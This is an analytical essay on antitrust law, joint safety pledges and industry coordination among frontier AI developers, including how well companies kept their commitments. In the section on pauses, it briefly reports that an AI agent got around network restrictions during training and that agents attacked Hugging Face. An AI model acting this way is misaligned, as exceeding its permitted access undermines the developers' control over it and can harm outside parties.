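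Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by asking a government to impose the terms. American antitrust law generally protects competitors who lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their other rivals, and a company that obeys a law isn't colluding. Ferguson's complaint about barriers to entry would still apply.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The legal risk became a lawsuit within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers.

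*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs say the plan began with the July statement by employees. They argue that slower progress would harm them by making their subscriptions less valuable.

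The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. The plaintiffs are suing over a slowdown, though Amodei gave much the same danger as a reason for one.

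The Associated Press reported the suit on 19 September, one day after it was filed. At that point the class had only been proposed, and the companies had not yet responded to requests for comment. The allegations are the plaintiffs' account, and filing them does not establish whether an agreement existed.

Proving an agreement could be difficult. Courts generally want more than evidence that competitors acted alike, and praising an essay doesn't commit anyone to a limit or a date. Private messages between the companies might be stronger evidence, and plaintiffs could demand them if the case gets past its early stages. The plaintiffs might also point to Anthropic's later delay of a training run, though Anthropic could reply that it would have made the same decision alone.

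The case also shows one difficulty in building a track record of joint commitments. Documents that would convince OpenAI that Anthropic had kept a joint promise to slow down could help a plaintiff prove that the two companies had made that promise.

Fear of a lawsuit can also make such a promise harder to keep. Suppose a court would award damages only if both developers slowed down, since customers could otherwise switch to the faster one. The expected damages reduce only R, the payoff when both keep the agreement. In the earlier assurance game with R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0, A had to be about 67% sure that B would keep the agreement before it was better off keeping it too. Expected damages of 1 raise that threshold to 80%. With expected damages of 2, A never does better by keeping the agreement, even if it is certain that B will.

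### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei thinks developers need a waiver for at least some of what he proposes. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between them, or at least enabled the talks by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Holland & Knight, he would like developers in democratic countries to coordinate on measures including limits on training compute, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. He also proposes checkpoints, where a model that shows a dangerous ability must pass certain safety tests before development continues.

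Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver. He cited aviation as an industry whose companies help each other with safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Altman had similarly said OpenAI need not "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin.

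Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they may be talking about different activities. Infocom reports that Lehane gave no details of the companies' joint work. If it consists of exchanging information about flaws and attacks, it probably needs no waiver. Limits on training compute carry much more legal risk. A waiver that covered only conversations wouldn't remove that risk, since the companies could still be sued for adopting a limit they had safely discussed.

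"Waiver" can also mean several things. Congress could pass an exemption that stops private lawsuits as well as federal ones. The Justice Department and the FTC can issue guidance about what they will tolerate, but according to Mondaq's analysis, this governs only their own enforcement. Courts may find the guidance persuasive, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, so a promise from the Justice Department would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

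The department can also tell companies, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a specific proposal. It relaunched the program on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew a 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes, as Lent and Schwartz (2026) recount in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*. That letter had lasted 39 years, longer than an AI agreement would need, but developers can't count on the next administration keeping theirs for even a year.

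Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting but that none had requested one, according to Perfil. Nylen (2026) reported in *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* that the administration was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to address threats from AI. By 7 October, however, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown goes much further than a narrow waiver for conversations, which makes Ferguson's suspicion easier to understand.

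Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a special antitrust exemption, though many would welcome guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, doesn't name the experts. One points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". Another objects to letting the agencies weigh safety against lost competition at all, partly because of the engineers' case. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins also thinks the existing routes leave more room for coordination than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

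This agreement among antitrust experts is good evidence that developers can share information about threats and study safety together without a new law. It is weaker evidence about a slowdown, because several of the experts think competitors shouldn't make such a deal, and one would prefer regulation. They may be right, but Amodei's point that the most restrictive terms need government help would still stand.

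### Could the terms be open to everyone?

Supporters of common terms reply that a rule need not apply equally to every company. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared proposals by Amodei, Hassabis and Altman and found that all three targeted a small class of frontier models, not AI in general. If a start-up with a weaker model needed only a narrow review costing $1 million, compliance would take 3% of its $50 million budget instead of 31%. The start-up would pay the full cost only when its model became as dangerous as the leaders' models.

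Other companies and the public could also help write the terms. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) defends voluntary standards developed through open processes with many kinds of participants as the best option when ideal regulation is out of reach. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the framework that AI companies proposed to the G7 leaders in June, but only if government and civil society are involved and there is a way to enforce the results.

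An open process can still favor the companies with the most staff to send to it. Abdu and Jacobs observe in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies building AI also play a key role in designing and marketing the evaluations. A leading company that helped design a test will know how to prepare for it. Publishing the pass mark, letting any company apply and giving newcomers votes on changes would address much of Gomez's complaint about the rating agencies, but would not remove this advantage.

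The leaders' support for a term is weak evidence of its purpose, since they could sincerely fear a disaster and also profit from the rule. The term's design is better evidence. Suppose every developer may use only 15% of its chips to make models more capable. A leader with a million chips could use 150,000 for this work and a start-up with 20,000 could use 3,000, so the leader would keep its fifty-to-one advantage. A common ceiling on what models can do would instead stop the leaders first and let everyone else catch up. Companies that only wanted to protect their lead would have little reason to propose such a ceiling, unless they expected to lift it before anyone caught up.

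Once terms are in force, their effects would be better evidence of whom they protect than their design. If the terms protect the public, serious incidents should become rarer at the companies they cover, and a newcomer that passes the tests should be able to release its model about as quickly as Google can. If incidents continue at the same rate while prices rise and fewer companies enter the market, the terms are mostly protecting the leaders. Regulators could start by comparing waiting times. If OpenAI waited six weeks for an evaluation and a start-up waited nine months for the same one, the queue would be a barrier to entry even if the test were fair.

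## Do companies keep joint promises?

The companies that signed joint pledges in 2023 and 2024 have had time to keep or break them. People who want to build trust first expect an earlier joint arrangement to make a company more reliable, so they would predict that members of the Frontier Model Forum keep their other promises better than outsiders do. Supporters of legislation expect companies to fail to keep promises when there is no penalty for breaking them, regardless of whom they have worked with before. Critics of the leading companies might also expect Forum members to keep their promises, but only because the leading companies tend to promise what they already do.

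### The White House commitments

The first comprehensive check of a joint AI pledge covered the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. Researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models or reports its safety test results. They searched for public evidence on all 16 signatories, judging each by its flagship model at the end of December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

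The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, and Apple did worst with 13.3%, though it had signed only in July 2024. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. None met the researchers' standard for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The companies averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and eight scored zero.

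The highest average, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated audio and images. This average is misleading because the researchers gave full marks to companies whose models don't produce either. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way.

Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, which the researchers give as 17% in their summary and about 23% in their company-by-company scores. The figures differ because the company-by-company scores give Palantir, a data-analysis company, credit for all three security indicators by default, as it isn't a frontier developer. Counting those as zero gives the lower figure. Ten of the other 15 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security but not described it, because doing so can help an attacker. But for each of the three indicators, at least one developer had published enough to get credit, so some disclosure seems possible.

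Grouping the companies in different ways gives the following averages.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% |
| Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not in the Forum | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Founded in 2015 or later | 6 | 53.3% |
| Founded before 2015 | 10 | 53.3% |

### Whether joining the Forum made the difference

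The six companies in the Forum at the end of 2024 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had the six highest scores, with a gap of about 34 points between them and the other signatories. The trust-first view predicts such a gap, but the scores come from a single date and the companies differ in many other ways.

The scoring method accounts for a small part of the gap. One indicator is whether a company shares information with other companies, and another is whether it belongs to a body that shares information about risks. Forum members got both points for being members. Without these indicators, the members' average falls to 72.6% and the others' rises to 42.1%, leaving a gap of about 30 points.

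The date of signing doesn't provide a test separate from Forum membership, because the companies that signed in July 2023 were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. That counts against the idea that signing early makes a company reliable, and is consistent with the idea that Forum membership does. But Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff in March 2024, so by the end of that year Inflection may have had few people left to carry out the promises or write about them.

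The effect of longer membership is also hard to judge. The Forum's four founders averaged 78%, while Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, each scored 67%. Ten more months in the Forum could have helped the founders, but it seems at least as likely that the companies already doing the most safety work founded the Forum.

A company's age, by contrast, had no visible effect. Anthropic, which was nearly four years old at the end of 2024, scored 80%, ahead of Microsoft at 73.3%. The six signatories founded since 2015 had the same average as the ten older ones, and scores varied widely in both groups. This is encouraging for a young company that wants others to trust it, though six companies are a small sample and none was founded after the pledge.

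The young companies that mainly sell their own models differed most from each other. OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 82%, while Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI averaged 39%. OpenAI and Anthropic were in the Forum, but they also had far more money and staff. A company with a large policy department can report on each commitment, while a company of 100 people may do some of the same work without describing it.

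The scores can't distinguish these cases, because the researchers counted a promise as unmet if they found no public evidence for it. Let c be the share of the indicators that a company really met, and d the share of those for which it left evidence. Its score is then roughly

score = c × d.

Suppose every company had met 80% of the indicators. The Forum members would get their 74.4% by documenting 93% of what they did, and the others would get their 40.7% by documenting 51%. The whole gap would then come from how much each group published. This assumption is extreme, and I doubt anyone would defend it for Apple, but the scores are consistent with a milder version.

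The method can also give companies too much credit. The researchers counted a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although its end-to-end encryption makes some abuse undetectable. Accepting the companies' own accounts would have given them even more credit. The researchers rejected Meta's claim that it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. They also rejected a claim by Salesforce, which cited a program for reporting security flaws without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

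They suspect that the July signatories did better because the commitments suited their businesses. Critics offer a similar explanation. The September signatories accepted essentially the same terms as the first seven, but some, such as protecting a frontier model's weights, made little sense for a company like Palantir. If the leaders scored well on terms that described their existing practice, their scores are weak evidence of what they would do when a promise was inconvenient.

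### What the Seoul signatories published

One part of the Seoul promise is easier to check because it called for a published document by a deadline. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, developers without a safety framework were to publish one before the AI Action Summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, bringing the total to 20.

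An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from around the time of the deadline, lists 11 published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. Seven companies had published nothing. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. By March 2025, METR had added Nvidia's framework, bringing the count to 12. Nvidia may have had a good excuse for being late, since the UK government was still adding companies to its list of signatories on 7 February, three days before the summit.

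In December 2025, METR again counted 12 companies with published policies, with no new ones in nine months. It listed six with nothing published: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as having failed to keep the commitment, which makes eight of 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones.

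The promise seems to have changed what some companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so the promise can explain at most nine of the 12 frameworks. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in early February 2025, and it is hard to explain that timing without the deadline. Only Nvidia followed after the deadline had passed.

Besides publishing a framework, the companies were to set a limit on risk, halt work that exceeded it, explain how they had chosen their thresholds and give specific examples, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta and xAI among them, though both had published something.

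METR's survey of December 2025 gives a rough idea of how many frameworks contained the main elements.

| Element | Signatories, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Published framework | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Thresholds and both kinds of halting condition | 6 |

The six in the last row are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. This count could slightly understate compliance, because a company can define intolerable risk without using capability thresholds. It could also overstate it, because METR recorded whether an element was present, not whether it was adequate. For instance, METR credits xAI with thresholds, although xAI's framework describes procedures it "may utilize".

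Forum members again did better. All six had published frameworks, compared with six of the 14 other signatories. If chance alone had decided which 12 companies published, all six members would have been among them only about 2% of the time. But three of the members had written their frameworks before making the promise. Of the 17 companies that still had to write one, all three Forum members did so, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time. This is only weak evidence that members are more reliable.

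Company age made more difference here than it did for the White House commitments. Six of the 12 signatories founded since 2015 published a framework, compared with six of the eight older ones. A gap at least this large in favor of the older companies would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that age matters. Nationality may also matter, since three of the six young companies that published nothing are Chinese.

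The eight companies that still had no such framework in December 2025 seem to have faced few consequences. Under the definition of accountability Rost uses, outsiders must be able to see what a company does, and a competent body must be able to make the company justify itself and impose consequences. Anyone could see that Mistral had published no framework, but the Seoul commitments gave nobody the power to demand an explanation or penalize it. Supporters of legislation would have predicted this weakness. Companies that did publish frameworks may have concluded that they could have gone without one too.

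### A dropped pledge and several pauses

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first is from September 2023, and five are from 2026. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

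In the payoff table, a developer that pauses while its rival carries on gets S, the worst result in either game. The old pledge committed Anthropic to accepting S if necessary. The new version commits it to pausing only when it is far enough ahead to lose little by doing so. This probably describes more accurately what Anthropic would have done anyway, and a rival may prefer an honest conditional promise to an unconditional one it doesn't believe. But the new promise is weakest when the leading companies are close together, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners.

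OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. That month's version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. If two companies have conditions like these, a single careless release by a third could lead both to loosen their promises.

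Neither company broke its framework by revising it, because both had reserved the right to do so. But Anthropic's revision may not fit with its promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model with excessive risk, which has no exception for a company that is behind its competitors. A strict reader could say Anthropic still owes the other signatories a pause that its own policy no longer requires. Because every signatory sets its own threshold, Anthropic could reply that it had only changed its view of which risks are tolerable. Nobody has the authority to decide between these readings. For a shared commitment to survive this kind of revision, the companies would have to agree on the threshold, or at least on how much notice to give before changing it.

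Later in 2026, both companies paused some of their work even though no joint agreement required it. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August, it said it had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for good results) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

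OpenAI went further in September, after one of its agents got around network restrictions during a training run. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press and other outlets reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of internal safety tests.

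The August pauses are at least consistent with a written promise. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached that level and stopped the work that didn't meet this requirement. But OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough, and it began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than a month after the first announcement. Because OpenAI had a framework before the Seoul summit, the pauses are better evidence for the value of a company's own policy than for that of a joint promise.

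The pauses are weak evidence of reliability. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so even a company with no interest in safety would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix its systems. If 95% of reliable companies and 70% of unreliable ones would pause after such an incident, a rival that initially saw a 50% chance that OpenAI was reliable should raise its estimate only to about 58%. Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence, because an unreliable company would find that harder to do. If 80% of reliable companies and 30% of unreliable ones would shelve the model, the estimate would rise from 50% to about 73%.

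Written policies were a poor guide to these events. A reader of only Anthropic's February revision might have expected the company to stop nothing while its rivals were close behind, and a reader of only the older pledge might have expected a much broader halt than the one in August. The companies' actions seem to have depended more on recent accidents than on anything they had signed. This is a problem for joint promises meant to prevent the first serious accident, because they have to work before a company has such an obvious reason to stop.

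### How to find out whether joining helps

The White House scores would be much more informative if someone had scored the same companies before they joined the Forum. Researchers could then compare how much each group changed:

effect of joining = (members' later score − members' earlier score) − (non-members' later score − non-members' earlier score).

Amazon and Meta are the obvious companies to study, because they joined ten months after they signed the White House commitments. They averaged 66.7% at the end of 2024, compared with 40.7% for the non-members. If their average in April 2024 had been 50% and the non-members' had been 32%, Amazon and Meta would have improved by 16.7 points and the non-members by 8.7, so the estimated effect of joining would be 8 points. The 26-point gap at the end of the year would greatly overstate that effect.

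The April figures are invented, but researchers could probably reconstruct real ones from archived copies of the companies' websites. They would need figures from several earlier dates, because Amazon and Meta may have been improving faster than the others before they joined the Forum. If so, joining could be a result of their growing interest in safety rather than a cause of it. Two companies would also be too few for a firm answer, and their experience might not apply to a start-up.

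The companies would also have to disclose the same things in the same form. Otherwise, a new member might just learn from the others how to publish more, which would raise d without changing c. California's SB 53 helps a little, because it requires every large developer to publish a framework, whether or not it belongs to the Forum. But a framework describes what a company intends to do, so to compare conduct, an outside evaluator would need similar access to members and non-members and would have to check the same promises at each.

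That list should include some promises that require the company to give something up, such as delaying a release until a test is finished. A well-funded company can meet most of the White House indicators without slowing down, so even a carefully measured improvement on them might not mean that companies would keep a joint limit on training. Future members offer the best chance for a proper test, because an evaluator could score each one before it joins and again a year later, alongside similar companies that stayed out.

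## Do newly founded developers join, and on what terms?

An evaluator can compare a company's conduct before and after it joins a group only if new companies join. The four views disagree about whether a company without a track record can be a party. People who want trust first would let it join small arrangements but make it wait for larger ones. Those who rely on checking would let it join any arrangement on its first day, as long as it let evaluators in. Supporters of legislation would have the law cover it whether or not it wanted to join. Critics of the leading companies care more about whether a newcomer had a say in the terms than about whether it may sign them.

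The governments that collected joint pledges don't seem to have asked for a track record. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter. When its four founders announced it in July 2023, they limited membership to organizations that develop and deploy frontier models and can demonstrate a strong commitment to safety. A company that hasn't yet deployed a frontier model doesn't qualify, even if it is careful about safety.

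Governments could admit new developers on easy terms because one signatory's failure did little harm to the others. Publishing a safety framework is about as much of a burden for Google whether or not xAI publishes one. Under a joint limit on training, however, a developer that complied while its rivals didn't would fall behind. Easy admission to the pledges therefore doesn't show that rivals would accept an unknown company into a stricter agreement.

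### How soon young companies sign

The table counts the months from a company's founding to its first shared commitment, or to December 2026 if it has none. For the older companies, the last column is based on METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks. "None found" means no public record was found, though a private company may have made promises it hasn't announced.

| Developer | Founded | First shared commitment | Months between | Safety framework published |
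|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2019 | White House, September 2023 | 45 to 56 | Yes |
| Zhipu | June 2019 | Seoul, May 2024 | 59 | No |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | White House, July 2023 | About 30 | Yes |
| Inflection | Early 2022 | White House, July 2023 | About 16 | No |
| Magic | 2022 | Seoul, joined after the summit | Exact date not found | Yes |
| xAI | March 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | 14 | Yes |
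| Mistral | April 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | 13 | No |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | 17 | No |
| Sakana AI | July 2023 | Paris Call, November 2026 (on one of two official lists) | 40 | None found |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | None found | 30 so far | None found |
| Black Forest Labs | 2024 | Paris Call, November 2026 | About 27 | None found |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | None found | 22 so far | None found |
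| Periodic Labs | 2025 | None found | Under 24 so far | None found |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | None found | 13 so far | None found |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs | End of 2025 | None found | About 12 so far | None found |

Some of these companies only aspire to be frontier developers. Black Forest Labs makes image models, Periodic Labs wants AI to run scientific experiments, and Ineffable Intelligence is a London start-up founded by David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher.

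Some of the waiting was unavoidable, because no shared frontier commitment existed until July 2023. Anthropic, for example, couldn't have signed one in 2021. Measured from July 2023 or the company's founding, whichever is later, the wait was zero for Anthropic and Inflection, two months for Cohere, about ten months for Mistral, xAI and Zhipu, and 17 months for DeepSeek.

Companies founded since 2024 do not appear to have signed, although Thinking Machines is already older than xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek was when each first signed, and Safe Superintelligence is almost twice as old as they were. Start-ups founded in late 2025 are too young to judge, since Mistral did not sign until it was 13 months old. But xAI and Mistral already offered their own models to the public when the British and South Korean governments collected signatures, and companies without public models may never have been invited.

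### The White House changed the scope for later signatories

The White House changed the text of its commitments for the second group of signatories. In July 2023, the commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. In the September version, they applied instead to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

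Suppose the best released model scores 100 on some index and a newcomer's best model scores 60. If the newcomer then trains a model that scores 80, it must test that model under the September wording but not under the July wording. If the White House had kept the July wording for Cohere or Stability AI, those companies could have signed and then released models for years before the model-specific terms applied to any of those models.

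Inflection signed the July commitments alongside the leading developers, although it was little more than a year old. That November it announced Inflection-2, by its own account the second most capable language model in the world. GPT-4 was still ahead, so on a literal reading the promise to test covered models before release didn't apply to Inflection's best model so far.

The September wording closed this gap, but it put the companies that were behind at a disadvantage. Cohere had to test a model scoring 80, while OpenAI could release a new one scoring 95 without having to test it. The sentence that decides which models are covered also differs between the two groups, which is a small exception to the idea of a shared commitment as one accepted in the same words.

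Neither version deals well with a company that has no model yet. Safe Superintelligence would have no "own best" to compare its first model with, so a lawyer could argue that the September wording covers everything the company builds, or that it covers nothing until the second model. A compute threshold would avoid this because it applies equally to a company's first model and later ones.

### Seoul and the Chinese commitments

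Several young companies were among those that promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks and hold back models that were too risky. The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network* names Cohere and Zhipu alongside Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Mistral and xAI also signed, each little more than a year after its founding.

Signing was easier for newcomers because they could set their own thresholds, and those without a safety framework had about nine months to produce one. The Seoul text also defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company well behind the leaders could therefore sign without any immediate effect on its products, much as it could under the White House's July wording.

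A newcomer can build the same delay into its own framework. Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, has a policy, quoted by METR, that promised detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models. The trigger for developing them was a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming ability. This is sensible for a small company because it postpones the expensive work until its models might be dangerous, but it also produces no evidence of reliability before then.

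Most Chinese developers weren't in Seoul, though not necessarily for lack of interest. The organizers had approached them before the summit, according to Singer, but only Zhipu signed there. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies accepted a set of domestic commitments. They promised to look for severe threats by red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures responsible for safety. They also promised to do more basic research on the risks of large models and to use frontier models to help solve global problems.

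The Seoul signatories had made similar promises on all these points. But the points omit the most demanding part of the Seoul text, a level of risk at which a company must stop. Singer also notes meaningful differences in scope between the two sets of commitments.

DeepSeek, which Singer calls previously little-known, signed in December 2024, a month before its R1 model made it famous. The think tank therefore brought in an important developer before most foreigners had an opinion of it. This is a good argument for admitting young companies early, because DeepSeek would have had much more to lose by accepting limits once it had built a reputation.

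The Chinese commitments do little to build trust between DeepSeek and OpenAI, however. OpenAI isn't a party to them and has no agreed way to ask whether DeepSeek did the red-teaming. Singer expects China's domestic initiatives to foreshadow eventual convergence with international ones, a pattern he has seen before. If so, a rival may learn more from DeepSeek's signature about the direction of Chinese policy than about DeepSeek. That could still be useful, because a company is more likely to keep a promise its government supports.

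### Accepting part of the EU code

The EU code of practice has three chapters. The transparency chapter commits signatories to documenting their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. The copyright chapter commits them to adopting a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the signals website owners use to keep their pages out of training data. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers whose models pose systemic risk. These developers must assess and reduce that risk, give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and report serious incidents. They must submit a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within 15 days if it seriously harms someone's health.

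According to the passage of the code that METR reproduces, a signatory also has to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. The Seoul commitments don't require companies to include a level their models haven't reached.

The companies that accepted the whole code include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Small companies get some help. For instance, they can ask the AI Office for support if they struggle to arrange the independent outside evaluations that the code requires in many cases.

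xAI, which accepted only the safety and security chapter, said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the AI Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and called the copyright provisions overreach. It still has to obey the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, but must show by other means that it does. For shared safety terms, this is a useful result. A company that would have rejected the whole package accepted the part that matters most to its rivals.

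Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta is almost 20 years older than Mistral, which signed, so a company's age was a poor guide to whether it would take part.

Mistral signed the code, so it may have a framework that outsiders haven't seen, despite the "No" in the table. METR counts only published frameworks, whereas signatories of the code give theirs to the AI Office and need to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce risk. The Commission could check Mistral's framework, but rivals such as Anthropic couldn't and would have to trust the Commission.

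### The Paris Call

In November 2026, President Macron of France brought together about 50 participants to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

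The Dutch government published a different list the next day. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI. The Canadian government had said that the declaration was open to new endorsements and still being updated, which would explain the extra countries but not the missing company. It is hard to hold companies to a joint promise if two official copies list different participants. The Dutch version also adds verification to the areas where participants agreed that results were urgent.

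Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support evaluation by qualified outsiders where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and to have a way of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Companies and governments jointly agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents.

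The wording is weaker elsewhere. Developers only "recognize the importance" of monitoring new abilities in real time, testing their models rigorously and protecting staff who report problems. They "acknowledge" the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards, for example by abliteration (editing the weights so that the model no longer refuses harmful requests).

The Paris declaration's terms leave room for open-weight developers, several of which signed. Signatories need to shut down only operations "within their control", so Mistral can comply while continuing to release weights. The declaration also refers to the benefits of open-weight development. A requirement to be able to shut down every copy of a model would have excluded these developers. Companies that want such a requirement would consider its absence a serious gap, but with it the declaration would probably have attracted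 fewer young developers.

The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. This promise requires little of a company in a country without such standards, but it would require more if the authorities wrote some. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA so far considers the declaration too weak. The signatories have not yet agreed on shared limits on risk, and BetaKit reports that nobody has said how the commitments will be enforced.

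Google and Meta did not join, nor did the American and Chinese governments, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. Google had already accepted similar duties in Seoul and Brussels, so the duties are unlikely to be the only reason it declined. Both companies also signed the White House Accord, according to CNA's list of signatories. Which agreements a company signs may depend as much on its relations with governments as on its views on safety.

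The Paris Call attracted newcomers and smaller companies, but few of its ten signatories train models close to the most capable of the day. Hugging Face, for example, mainly hosts other people's models, and Synthesia makes AI video presenters.

### Why a newcomer signs or stays away

Companies usually say they signed a commitment because of their principles. Anthropic, for example, said the EU code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which the company had long supported. A company would say something like this whatever its motive, so its situation can be better evidence of why it signed than its statement.

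One benefit of joining is access to governments. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a company then three and a half years old, joined heads of government and the chiefs of OpenAI and Anthropic for the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color. European leaders had their own reason to want him there. When the G7 countries met AI executives in June, the White House had just forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline, and SecurityWeek reports that the dispute fueled European distrust of American dominance in AI. A government with that concern may care more about including a local developer than about the developer's track record.

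Signing also doesn't stop a company from lobbying against the rules. In July 2025, Mensch joined dozens of European executives in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act. Mistral announced the same month that it would sign the code of practice. The two positions are compatible because the code made it easier to comply with a law that Mistral disliked.

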